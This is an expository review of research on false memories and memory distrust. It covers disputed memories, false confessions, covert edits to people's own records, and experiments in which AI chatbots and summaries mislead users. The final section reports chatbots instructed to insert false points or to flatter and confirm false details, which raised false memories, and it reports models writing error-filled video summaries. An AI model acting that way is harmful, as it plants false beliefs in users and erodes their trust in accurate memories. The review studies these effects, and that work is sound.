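The values of d are only roughly comparable, because the studies calculated them differently. Belief fell in every experiment. Recollection usually fell too, by less than belief in some experiments and by about as much in others.

People can keep remembering an event long after they stop believing it happened. Otgaar, Scoboria and Smeets (2013), in *Experimentally evoking nonbelieved memories for childhood events*, persuaded some people that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children and then told them they had not. About 13 percent of the adults stopped believing in the ride but still remembered it, and a month later their ratings of these memories resembled those for real events. Because these memories were false, the result can only suggest that a true memory would last as well.

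Wang and colleagues also measured whether people acted on their changed beliefs, as the user does by delivering on the wrong day. Some circles had come with a loud noise, and students tended to avoid the pictures that had preceded those circles. When offered a choice between one of these pictures and a safe alternative, they chose the picture linked to the noise 34 percent of the time without feedback and 44 percent of the time after false feedback. The second figure did not differ significantly from the 50 percent expected with no avoidance.

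Wang and colleagues report a much larger effect among the 29 students who had avoided these pictures in the condition without feedback. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because people selected for extreme scores in one condition tend to score closer to average in another. The remaining 23 students shifted in the opposite direction, as this would predict. The modest change from 34 to 44 percent is the safer estimate.

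### Memory distrust and the police interview

The researchers in these experiments disputed particular memories, but police interviewers have sometimes attacked a suspect's memory as a whole. Gudjonsson and MacKeith discussed such cases in a 1982 chapter on false confessions, where they introduced the term memory distrust. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes the model that Gudjonsson later developed, in which conditions such as isolation combine with a person's existing vulnerabilities and their mental state at the time. The person may stop trusting their memory, rely on the interviewer's account and confess to something they did not do. Some then form false memories of having done it.

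Dudek and Polczyk illustrate this with the American case of Paul Ingram, whose daughters accused him of sexual abuse. Detectives got him to agree that his daughters would not lie, and he became convinced that he could have repressed the memories. He first confessed without details. After visualising scenes that the detectives suggested, he supplied details of crimes that, in Dudek and Polczyk's account, never happened. Ingram lost trust in his memory before he formed the false memories. The explanation about repression made that loss of trust possible, because it meant he could be guilty even though he remembered no abuse.

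*The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, a 1996 paper by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, reports a laboratory experiment in which students typed letters that another person read aloud. They had been warned that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key, though none of them had. Of the 75 students, 69 percent signed a confession. About 28 percent later told someone else, out of the experimenter's hearing, that they had caused the crash, and 9 percent invented details of how it happened.

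The person reading the letters worked for the researchers and, for half of the students, told the accuser that they had seen the student press the key. All of the students who typed fast and faced this witness signed a confession; 65 percent of them seemed to believe they were guilty, and 35 percent supplied details. Students may have signed only to comply, but they had little reason to repeat the confession to a stranger unless they believed it. Typing fast presumably left them with a poor memory of which keys they had pressed, which made it harder to reject the witness's claim.

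In *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2009), Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade had participants play a computerised gambling game, then falsely accused them of taking money from the bank when they should have paid it back. Some participants saw a video altered to show them doing this, while others only heard that such a video existed. Those who saw the video confessed more readily and were more likely to believe they had done it.

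In both accusation experiments, people replaced an accurate belief ("I didn't do that") with a false one. The user with the deadline may lose the accurate belief without adopting a false one. In Kassin and Kiechel's experiment, three times as many students accepted their guilt as could describe what they had supposedly done, which suggests that this kind of loss is easier to cause than a detailed false memory.

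### How questionnaires measure memory distrust

Researchers measure memory distrust with two main questionnaires. The Squire Subjective Memory Questionnaire covers the fear of forgetting, and the Memory Distrust Scale covers the fear of false remembering. Larry Squire and colleagues devised the first in 1979 for patients who complained about their memory after electroconvulsive therapy, and later researchers adapted it for wider use. People rate 18 abilities, such as recalling names they are sure they know, from "disastrous" to "perfect". Nash and colleagues published the second in 2023. Its 20 statements include one that some of the person's memories may come entirely from imagination.

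The two fears are related but distinct, as scores on the two scales correlated at 0.46 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People who scored high on the Memory Distrust Scale reported somewhat stronger recollections on average, but slightly less belief than lower scorers with equally strong recollections.

One item on that scale asks whether people often look for physical evidence, such as photographs, to check what they remember. A user who learns to check the client's original email before accepting the assistant's date would therefore score as more distrustful, even if the habit protects an accurate memory. Researchers who used only this scale to study assistants could mistake good checking for harm.

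### Telling people that their memory is unreliable

Zhang and colleagues tried to create the two kinds of distrust in an experiment. They showed 622 participants 40 pictures online, for three seconds each. The next day, the participants took a recognition test with 20 of those pictures and 20 new ones.

One group received feedback designed to make them think they remember things that never happened. The program corrected them whenever they called a new picture old. Each time they correctly recognised an old picture, there was also a one-in-five chance that the program would falsely label it new. They then saw a summary saying that they made more of these errors than the average participant. Another group received matching feedback about forgetting, and a control group received none. Everyone then took a second test with the other 20 old pictures and 20 more new ones, and the most accurate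 tenth earned a three-dollar bonus.

Performance on such a test depends on how well people can tell old pictures from new ones, and on how much evidence they require before they answer "old". The response criterion is that second quantity, the threshold for answering "old". If H is the share of old pictures that a person calls old and F is the share of new pictures that the person calls old, the criterion is

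c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. That position is zero for a share of 50 percent, positive for a larger share and negative for a smaller one. A higher c means the person is more cautious. The next table shows three imaginary people taking a test with 20 old and 20 new pictures.

| | Old pictures called old | New pictures called old | Correct answers out of 40 | c |
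|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14 | 6 | 28 | 0 |
| Cautious | 12 | 4 | 28 | 0.29 |
| Lenient | 16 | 8 | 28 | −0.29 |

All three people get 28 answers right. The cautious person makes two fewer false recognitions than the neutral person, but denies having seen two pictures that the neutral person recognises. A person's criterion for saying they recognise a picture is therefore separate from their accuracy, and feedback can change the criterion without damaging memory.

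In the experiment, the average criterion was 0.16 in the control group, 0.40 among people told that they falsely remember, and −0.15 among people told that they forget. These shifts are about as large as the differences between rows in the table, so the feedback changed people's answers to about two of every 20 old pictures and two of every 20 new ones. People told that they falsely remember also rated their belief and recollection lower than the control group did, and belief dropped more.

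Half the pictures in the test were new, so extra caution prevented about as many errors as it caused. The tradeoff is probably worse in everyday life, because if most of a user's memories of their deadlines are accurate, extra caution will make them reject more true memories than false ones.

The evidence that the feedback made people distrust their memory is much weaker. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to remember things that had not happened. The average was 4.49 among those told that they do this and 3.96 in the control group. The result for forgetting was similar, at 5.07 against 4.52. Both differences were about d = 0.23, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to call the manipulation adequate only if d was at least 0.8. Participants' ratings of their distrust also did not predict how cautious they were.

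Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations. To win the bonus, people may have started choosing "new" whenever they were unsure, without thinking any worse of their memory. When asked how far they had taken their tendency to make errors into account, about 60 percent answered 5 or more out of 7. Alternatively, the feedback may have lowered their confidence in recognising pictures, while the question asked about memory in general. The measure was also noisy because it relied on a single question.

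The researchers excluded 28 people who said they doubted the feedback, including any who mentioned gaslighting, so the results describe only people who did not openly question it. The excluded people were about 4 percent of those who finished the experiment. Most participants therefore seem to have accepted the program's feedback on their memory, even though it could mark a fifth of their correct recognitions as errors.

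Dudek and Polczyk had more success at lowering trust. Some of their 279 participants first had to recall eight childhood events, a task chosen because its difficulty makes people think their memory is poor. They then had two minutes to memorise 60 words, and a computer falsely told them they had done badly compared with others. Finally, they read vague statements about memory that apply to almost anyone, such as having a word on the tip of the tongue. Their agreement with a statement that they trusted their ability to remember fell from 70.7 to 52.8, while the control group's went from 69.3 to 70.8.

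Differences between the two experiments could explain their contrasting results. Dudek and Polczyk combined several techniques, asked a direct question about trust, and compared each person's answers before and after the intervention. Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict errors, and did so only after giving the feedback.

Dudek and Polczyk tested whether people who trust their memory less are more prone to imagination inflation, in which imagining an event makes people more confident that it happened. Participants rated how likely various events were to have happened to them before the age of ten, and later imagined some of them. Confidence rose by 0.74 points on an 8-point scale for imagined events and by 0.18 for the others. Lowering people's trust in their memory did not reliably increase this effect, and neither of the study's two questionnaire scores predicted it.

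This null result supports treating the two harms separately. People's trust in their memory fell by a quarter, but they did not become measurably more likely to adopt false memories. A study that measured only false memories would have missed the drop in trust. Dudek and Polczyk did not measure the other harm, so they did not test whether people also stopped believing in childhood events that really had happened.

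### From one dispute to lasting distrust

How far doubt spreads seems to depend on what the person hears. The students who heard "you only imagined that action" doubted that action but still believed in the ones the researcher did not challenge. The people who heard that they often remember things falsely became more cautious about pictures that nobody had yet asked them about. That fits the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the bonus for accuracy. A better test would use the same memories for everyone and give each kind of remark to different people.

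None of these experiments tested the slower erosion of trust modelled in the previous section. Scoboria and colleagues disputed eight memories per person in one session and did not measure trust in memory afterwards. Zhang and colleagues, and Dudek and Polczyk, did measure it, but only in the session in which they had tried to lower it. Ethics also limits such research. Researchers normally tell participants the truth at the end, which should undo some of the distrust they set out to study, and they cannot reproduce the isolation and pressure of a police interview.

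A closer test would follow people for weeks while an assistant disputed some of their correct memories and some of their incorrect ones. It would measure their trust in their own memory before, during and after, and record whether they began to give up true memories that the assistant had never mentioned. Disputing incorrect memories too would matter, because people who lose trust only when they are wrong are learning something accurate about themselves.

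## Experiments that alter people's own records

Unlike a researcher who tells people that their memory is wrong, an assistant that changes a calendar entry may not alert the user to any dispute, so the outcome depends first on whether the user notices the change. Psychologists have studied this by secretly editing word lists, questionnaires and witness statements that people had filled in or written themselves.

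### Adding a word to a saved list

In psychology, cognitive offloading means saving information outside one's head instead of memorising it. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, tested what happens when someone tampers with the saved copy. In their first experiment, 72 students each heard four lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed the words into a text file as they listened. After each list the screen went dark, and the students counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. They then got the file back and used it to write down the words they had heard, rating from 0 to 100 percent how confident they were that each word had been on the list.

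The file stayed intact for the first three lists, which gave the students reason to trust it. During the pause after the fourth list, the researcher opened the file from another computer and inserted a word at the top or in the middle. All 72 students copied it down. When the word was in the middle, their confidence that they had heard it averaged 79 percent, compared with 89 percent for the real words. When it was at the top, confidence averaged 46 percent, and 17 of the 36 students in that group gave the word a confidence of zero. They may have thought their task was to write down whatever the file contained.

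The researchers next asked whether anything had stood out in the final list. Of the students who had the extra word at the top, 36 percent noticed it, compared with 8 percent of those who had it in the middle. The researchers then admitted that they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. A random guess would be right about 5 percent of the time.

The second and third experiments, with 40 and 120 students, added a surprise test without the file. Students saw words one at a time and said whether each had been on the final list. The third experiment also replaced copying with a direct question about each word, so students could not accept the insertion merely by copying it.

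| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the inserted word | Top / middle | Middle | Top / middle |
| Judged, with the file open, that they had heard it | 47% / 86% | 53% | 77% / 78% |
| Picked it out when told a word might be fake | 53% / 28% | 28% | 27% / 18% |
| Remembered it later, without the file | Not tested | 60% | 50% / 45% |
| Remembered real words from the final list | Not tested | 66% | 70% |
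| Said that words from the third list were on the final list | Not tested | 40% | 35% |
| Said that new words were on the final list | Not tested | 2.5% | 4% |

In the first two experiments, the judgments with the file open treat 50 percent confidence as the threshold for a yes.

About half the students came to remember a word that nobody had read to them. Students also often placed words from the third list on the final list, apparently because they recognised a word but had forgotten where they had met it. They had also just read the inserted word in their own file. After Risko and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the inserted word did not differ significantly from third-list words in either experiment. Much of the false memory may therefore be confusion about the source of a familiar word. The user with the deadline could make the same mistake, seeing 21 March in the calendar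 and later remembering it as the date the client gave.

### Why the extra word is hard to spot

The inserted word had good cover, because the students had forgotten many of the real ones. In the second experiment they failed to recognise 34 percent of the real words from the final list, and they correctly rejected 97.5 percent of the new words. If p is the chance that any given word in the file is fake, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unrecognised word is fake:

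P = 0.975p / [0.975p + 0.34(1 − p)]

A student who thinks that one word in a hundred might be fake should put the chance that an unfamiliar word is fake at about 3 percent. Even a student who knows that one of 20 words is fake should put it at only 13 percent, because six or seven real words will also seem unfamiliar. These figures are rough because the surprise test came later and students also confused one list with another. Still, after three lists without trouble, it was sensible for students to accept a word they did not remember.

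Users are more likely to notice a changed date than an invented appointment. If a user remembers that an appointment was on 14 March, a different date conflicts with that memory. If the assistant invents an appointment, the user may assume they forgot it.

If people accept insertions because the file has always been reliable, learning that it is not should protect them. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* by telling people about the first insertion and then making another. In their first experiment, with 32 students, the researchers used a message after the fourth list to tell each student which word they had added to the file and ask whether the student had noticed. Nineteen percent said yes. Acceptance of an inserted word fell from 94 percent on the fourth list to 72 percent on the fifth.

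The second experiment, with 160 people online, had a comparison group who never received the message. Participants typed only the words they believed they had seen. Among those who received the message, the share who typed the inserted word fell from 78 percent before the message to 41 percent afterwards, while in the comparison group it fell from 65 to 58 percent. The share of the alerted group who typed the genuine word next to the insertion barely changed, from 93 to 90 percent. One specific, truthful alert therefore helped people find the false entry without making them reject true ones, although about two in five still accepted the false one.

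A third experiment, with another 160 participants, varied how hard people tried to remember. Before the fourth list, the researchers told half of them that they would not have their file at the test, then gave it to them anyway. In that group, 44 percent typed the inserted word, compared with 66 percent of those who had expected the file. Memorising the list probably helped, but the unexpected return of the file may also have made people suspicious.

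### Showing people answers they never gave

A second line of research began with preferences. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They noticed only 26 percent of the switches. Some explained the choice they had not made, for example by praising earrings that only the rejected woman wore. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness". When Merckelbach and colleagues secretly raised two of people's own ratings of psychological symptoms, such as unpleasant thoughts, 63 percent accepted both changes. A week later, those people still rated the altered symptoms higher than the other participants did.

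Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, review this work and describe two experiments of their own from 2016, which extended it to eyewitness memory. They introduced the term "memory blindness" for cases where people do not notice a change to their own account of an event and their memory later shifts to match it.

In the first experiment in Cochran's *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (2015), students watched a slideshow in which someone steals a woman's wallet. They then answered ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. About 15 minutes later they saw their answers again, but three of the ten had been moved four points along the scale. Someone who had said the thief was 5 feet 10 inches tall might now read 6 feet. Half the students were told that these were their own answers, and the other half that they were another participant's.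 After another delay, everyone answered the ten questions again. Of the 180 students who completed the experiment, Cochran analysed the answers of the 165 who passed the attention checks.

Students changed 61 percent of the altered answers and 41 percent of the unaltered ones. When they changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the alteration 81.5 percent of the time, so about half of all altered answers moved that way. Only about a fifth of the unaltered answers moved in any one direction. The average shift was about one point of the four.

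It is unclear how many students noticed the alterations. Only 4 percent described anything related to them when Cochran asked whether something had seemed odd, but up to 36 percent showed some sign of suspicion. By one of his two measures, answers attributed to another participant changed memory more than answers attributed to the student. He suggests that students could catch an error in their own answers but had no way to check a stranger's. He also chose the direction of each change at random, so some alterations moved people closer to the truth, and the experiment measured influence on memory in general, not only damage to it.

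In the second experiment, 379 participants watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of six photographs. Some later saw a different face presented as their choice, and over half of them missed the switch. When they viewed the lineup again, 54 percent of those who had missed it chose differently, compared with 13 percent of those who had noticed.

Of the people who missed the switch, 54 percent changed their choice. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* reports that they all switched to match the false feedback, but *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) reports that only 57 percent of them picked the planted face. So about 31 percent of the people who missed the switch adopted the false answer, and another 23 percent moved to a third face. This second group gave up their original answer without accepting the planted one, much as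 a user might stop believing a date was the 14th without accepting that it was the 21st. Some of them would probably have changed their minds anyway, since a few people do so even without false feedback.

The gap between 54 and 13 percent should also be interpreted cautiously, because people were not randomly assigned to notice or miss the switch. Witnesses with a vague memory of the thief would be more likely to miss a switched photograph and more likely to choose differently the next time, even if the false feedback had no effect. *Choice Blindness as Misinformation*, a thesis on a similar lineup experiment, reports no behavioural or personality factor that distinguished people who noticed the switch from those who missed it.

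Other lineup experiments found much weaker effects. Stille and colleagues describe one series in which participants missed at most 6 percent of the switches. A day later only two of 37 people chose a different face, and neither chose the one the experimenters had planted.

A record can also mislead when nobody has altered it. Cochran and colleagues discuss a woman who survived a shooting in 2003 and could not pick the suspect out of a lineup. While she was in hospital, medicated and unable to speak, police asked her suggestive questions until she identified him. She later did not remember the interview, but after going over her answers she became certain and testified that she "always knew it was him". Prosecutors dropped the case in 2014, more than eight years after the suspect's conviction. Her recorded answers reflected the questions more than her memory. An AI assistant would create a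 similar record if it noted a user's grudging agreement to a date ("fine, the 21st").

### How often witnesses catch changes to their statements

An inquiry into the Hillsborough disaster, a fatal crush at an English football match, found that police had deliberately altered 164 witness statements, according to Scientific American. Witnesses may not see their statements again until a trial months later, so researchers have tested how well people recognise tampering after a delay.

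In a 2007 experiment by Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson, participants described a mock crime, and the experimenter made six changes while transcribing each account. Participants then checked the transcript for mistakes. Those who read it aloud found 71.6 percent of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found 15 percent. A user who asks an assistant to read out a calendar or a document is in the same position as the listeners.

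In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) expected people to be better at noticing changes to text they had typed themselves. Participants watched a film of an assault, then typed, saved and printed a statement. The experimenter secretly changed up to four details in the file, such as a bystander's hair colour or whether the attacker pushed the victim to the ground. Later, participants reread the statement and answered questions about ten details, including the altered ones.

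Participants detected 89 percent of the changes when they reread the statement within half an hour, 88 percent after two days and 54 percent after a month. These figures include changes they mentioned only at the end, when the researchers told them that some statements contained changes. During the interview itself, they objected to 74, 75 and 37 percent.

Part of the drop after a month came from a change in the test. In the last experiment, the researchers replaced an easily detected alteration, which moved the scene to a parking lot, with one in which the bystanders walked away with their bicycles instead of riding. Participants caught the new alteration only 10 percent of the time. Delay still made a significant difference. For the three details shared by all the experiments, detection fell from about 90 percent to 84 and then 69 percent.

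People who already doubt their memory may be easier to mislead. Van Bergen and colleagues found in 2010 that participants who distrusted their memory were more likely to accept misinformation in a transcript of their own statement. This is only a correlation, but it fits the erosion model.

Forgetting cannot explain every failure to notice an altered record. Sagana and colleagues found that their participants had originally reported at least 97 percent of the altered details correctly. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* discusses a field study in which people who immediately objected to a switched photograph had been no more accurate in the original lineup than those who missed the switch. People may not compare a record with their memory when they have no reason to suspect the record.

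### What people conclude when they notice

An unnoticed change to a record can create a false memory. Someone who notices a mismatch has to decide whether to doubt their memory, the record or both. The experiment by Stille and colleagues shows this choice most clearly. They showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and had them mark how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses" on a line 96 millimetres long. The experimenters used stickers on the form to replace three of the answers, moving the marks by an average of 56 millimetres. An experimenter then went through the form with each participant and asked them to explain the answers.

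Participants corrected 61 percent of the altered answers, and they caught large changes more often than small ones. Yet only eight of the 54 suspected tampering, and five of those mentioned it only at the end. The others who made corrections said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line, and one apologised for having been "sloppy" when filling out the form.

These participants kept their memory of the film and assumed the form was genuine, so they blamed their own carelessness. A user who finds the 21st in the calendar might likewise think "I must have typed it wrong" and change it back. This corrects the deadline, but the user has taken the blame for the assistant's mistake and has less reason to check the assistant's other entries. After several such incidents, the user might start to feel unreliable without having misremembered anything.

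When participants corrected an altered answer, 64 percent of their new marks were closer to the false answer than the original had been, by a small distance on average. Many of the original marks were probably near the end of the line, which left more room to move towards the false answer than away from it. The effect was much larger when participants missed a change. On a later questionnaire, 68 percent of these answers moved towards the alteration, whereas only 19 percent of unaltered answers changed at all. But participants had just defended the false answers aloud and may have wanted to stay consistent.

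Self-blame can also follow an open dispute about what someone said. Cochran and colleagues describe a suspect in a murder case whose former wife, working with an investigator, falsely told him that he had once confessed to her. He denied it. Months later he accepted that he had confessed and said so in court, though he said he had no memory of confessing. He may have been trying to please her, because he hoped to reconcile.

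There is less evidence that people come to doubt records in general. Participants in the experiments by Sagana and colleagues wrongly suspected only 23 unaltered details, although each of the 101 interviews covered six such details. Caution may still lead people to leave out true entries. In the second experiment by Pereira and colleagues, people who rejected the inserted word had typed 80 percent of the genuine words on the earlier lists, while those who accepted it had typed 93 percent. This difference existed before any tampering, so the people who caught the false word seem to have been more cautious from the start.

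A vague warning could also easily lead people to suspect a genuine entry. In their first experiment, Risko and colleagues told students that a word might be fake, and 72 percent of those whose list had a word inserted in the middle picked a genuine word instead. The students had to choose something, so they may not have sincerely doubted the word they picked.

All these researchers measured whether people noticed the changes, and most also measured what people later remembered or how confident they were in particular items. None reports asking participants afterwards how much they trusted their own memory, so the evidence that noticing leads to self-doubt is mainly remarks like the apology for being sloppy.

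### From word lists to calendars and contracts

Risko and colleagues argue that their experiments understate the danger in everyday life. Their students got the file back after less than a minute, whereas people consult calendars and notes after weeks or months. As with the saved list, people write things in a calendar so that they don't have to remember them, and the record is usually right.

But the students lost nothing by accepting a wrong word, while a user who misses a deadline can lose a client. Someone who cares about a date may remember it better and look more closely. Users also often have other evidence, such as an email, which the students lacked. The researchers who edited the lists added a word, whereas an assistant that moves a deadline replaces something the user knew. The altered witness statements are closer to that case, and people caught most of those changes for at least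 two days.

The slideshow answers are a weaker match. A witness who marks a thief's height on a scale is estimating, so a two-inch change may still fall within the range the witness considers possible. A user who remembers a date exactly would not consider a change from the 14th to the 21st possible, though a user who remembers only "around the middle of March" could accept it.

Users could be much less likely to notice a change in a contract than Sagana's participants were to notice one in their own accounts. Those participants had written only a short account of a film lasting under three minutes, and the interviewer directed their attention to each altered detail. A contract is long, someone else may have drafted it, and the user may never have memorised the clause that changes. If the user skims it after an assistant has tidied the wording, nobody points out what changed. A dispute over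 a changed payment term may begin only when the other party produces its own copy, and by then the user may remember the altered term as the original.

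## Experiments with AI chatbots, summaries and images

In most of the earlier experiments, a researcher edited participants' files or disputed their memories. In newer experiments, an AI system does this instead. Most of the newer experiments count false memories, but two also measured participants' confidence in their correct memories, with different results.

### A chatbot that slipped in false points

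In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After an unrelated task, one group of 36 went straight to a memory test. Before the test, two other groups read a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and another two discussed the article with it. In each pair, the model kept to the article for one group and mixed false points with true ones for the other. The test had 15 questions about whether a point had appeared in the article, ten about real points and five about false ones. People answered yes, no or unsure and rated their confidence in each answer.

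Hedrih (2026) writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the people who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories of any group and recalled the fewest real points. They were also less confident in their true memories than people who had read an honest summary or talked to an honest chatbot. The user who starts to doubt 14 March loses confidence in a similar way.

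Accounts of the misleading summary's effect differ. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was small and could have been due to chance. According to Deccan Herald, Pataranutaporn said that misleading summaries, like misleading chats, left people remembering less of the true information and less confident in it. These accounts are compatible if the averages moved in the expected direction but the differences were not statistically significant. With two groups of 36, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, so this one could easily have missed a smaller effect. The misleading summary may therefore have done some harm, though clearly less than the misleading conversation.

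Conversation could be worse than reading because a person in a discussion has to respond to each false point and perhaps repeat it, whereas a reader can skim. A discussion may also take longer and bring up the same point more than once.

An honest summary or chat repeats the article's real points, which should make people surer of them. The misleading group may have been less confident in its true memories because it missed this review, or because the false points shook its confidence. The group that went straight to the test is the right comparison for separating these explanations, because it had neither the review nor the false points. Pataranutaporn and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that the interventions "diminished participants' confidence in recalling accurate information".

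Some of that doubt may have been reasonable. Someone who has just read an article and then hears a well-informed discussion that doesn't quite match it has reason to be less sure of the details. It would be more worrying if people had lost confidence in points the chatbot never mentioned. In the second study by Scoboria and colleagues, doubt was limited to the actions that the researcher disputed. But those students were recalling their own actions, and someone recalling an article may find it harder to separate a false point from the true ones around it.

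### A chatbot that agreed with the witness

An earlier experiment from the same research group found no such loss of confidence. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. One group then went directly to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

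One group answered these questions in an online survey, and another answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with whatever the person said. When someone confirmed that there was a camera, it said the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

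Everyone answered 25 test questions on the same day and again a week later. The first two columns of figures give the share of the five false details that people accepted. The last two give average confidence in true memories, where a higher number means more confidence.

| Before the test | False details accepted, same day | False details accepted, a week later | Confidence in true memories, same day | Confidence in true memories, a week later |
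|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 20.4% | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 2.22 | 2.14 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 2.14 | 2.01 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 2.26 | 2.16 |

The survey produced the usual misinformation effect, in which misleading information about an event changes what people report about it. The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more or less than the survey, but the agreeing chatbot misled them significantly more than either. The chat format therefore seems to matter less than the agreeing chatbot's feedback, which endorsed the false detail and repeated it with embellishments.

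Chan and colleagues describe the 36.4 percent in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of users' responses. It is a share of responses, because the average person accepted 1.82 of the five false details. The share of people who accepted at least one must have been higher. The standard deviation was 1.24, and for any set of counts the share of people above zero satisfies

share ≥ mean² / (mean² + standard deviation²) = 1.82² / (1.82² + 1.24²) ≈ 0.68

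At least two thirds of the people in the chatbot group accepted one or more false details. If only a small, gullible minority had accepted them, the number accepted would have varied more from person to person. Some people would have made mistakes anyway, since those who saw none of the misleading questions still accepted 10.8 percent of the false details.

The false memories from the agreeing chatbot lasted a week, but its effect compared with doing nothing shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The gap shrank because the people who had gone directly to the first test accepted almost twice as many false details the second time. They may have forgotten more of the video, or the first test may have introduced the false details to them.

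Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly across the four groups on either day. On the first day, the agreeing chatbot's group differed negligibly from the group asked no questions, by about 0.06 standard deviations. The scripted chatbot's group was lower by about half a standard deviation, which might deserve a larger study despite the nonsignificant overall result.

The agreeing chatbot probably left confidence intact because it told people they were right. It would also have agreed with someone who answered that the robbers had come on foot. The chatbot in *Slip Through the Chat* raised points that did not match what people had read. If this difference explains the two results, an assistant that flatters its users could give them false memories without making them doubt anything, while one that contradicts them could cause both false memories and doubt. But the experiments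 also used different materials, a video in one and an article in the other. A fairer test would use the same material for everyone and vary only whether the chatbot agreed.

Chan and colleagues also looked at which people were easier to mislead. People with less chatbot experience were more susceptible, but so were people more familiar with AI technology. This makes it hard to say whether experience with AI would protect the user with the deadline.

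### Summaries of events that people saw

In both chatbot experiments, the researchers had the AI system mislead people. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first measured how many errors AI systems make when asked to be accurate. They used two animated clips from memory research, each about 25 seconds long, in which a red car approaches an intersection, turns and hits a pedestrian. The only difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

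The researchers had two models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, summarise each clip five times, and asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words with no speculation. All 20 summaries contained errors, between seven and 21 each, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Nineteen did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Thirteen got a critical detail wrong, and 12 added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 percent of the central details. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

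The numbers are striking for such a simple clip, and they show that widely used systems could fail badly at this task. But they come from one prompt and two clips made with a video game's graphics, and both models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. They therefore don't give an error rate for other systems or for ordinary recordings.

In the second part of the work, people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later. They read a summary of the clip and then answered 12 two-choice questions. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports 331 participants, which is the number who finished both sessions. After the attention checks, 328 remained.

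Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those whose summary named the wrong one. Whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI system or to a person made no significant difference. Participants' trust in AI did not protect them from being misled. They remembered other things well, with 96.6 percent correctly answering whether the scene took place by day or at night.

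This result applies to the deadline case. A user who agreed to a 14 March deadline in a video call might read an AI recap two days later that gives the 21st, and then act on the recap. Participants in the experiment saw the summary just before the test, and people likewise tend to read a recap just before they need the information. In the 1978 experiments that introduced the stop-sign and yield-sign materials, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information did more harm just before a test than straight after the event.

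The 39-point gap does not reveal how many people came to remember the wrong sign. Some may have remembered the right one until the summary made them unsure, and then guessed. Let s be the share of all participants who would have chosen the right sign after an accurate summary but chose the wrong one because the misleading summary named it. Let u be the share who would also have been right, but whom the misleading summary reduced to guessing. Half of the guessers will still be right, so

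0.836 − s − u/2 = 0.448, which gives s + u/2 = 0.388

If nobody guessed because of the conflict, about 39 percent of participants took the wrong sign from the summary. But the results would be the same if only 19 percent did so and another 40 percent became unsure and guessed. In that case the summary would have caused much lost confidence, rather than mostly false belief. An "unsure" option, like the one in *Slip Through the Chat*, would help to distinguish the two.

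The gap also doesn't show how many correct memories the misleading summary damaged. Some people in the accurate group had probably forgotten the sign and answered correctly because they had just read about it. A third group that read no summary would show how much of the gap came from the accurate summary improving people's answers and how much came from the misleading one making them worse.

People who had forgotten the sign acted sensibly if they followed the summary. Even those who half remembered the sign may have had good reason to trust the summary, since video summaries usually get something as simple as a road sign right. The error counts suggest that these two models deserved less trust, but participants had no way of knowing that.

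The researchers, not the models, introduced the errors in the misleading summaries used in the memory test. They replaced parts of AI-written summaries with AI-written text from other outputs, so that a person who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign. SmarterArticles is only partly right to argue that this matters less than it seems because the first part of the study found such errors to be routine. The models often got critical details wrong, but their most consistent failure was to leave out the collision, and the memory test did not examine the effect of reading a summary with that omission.

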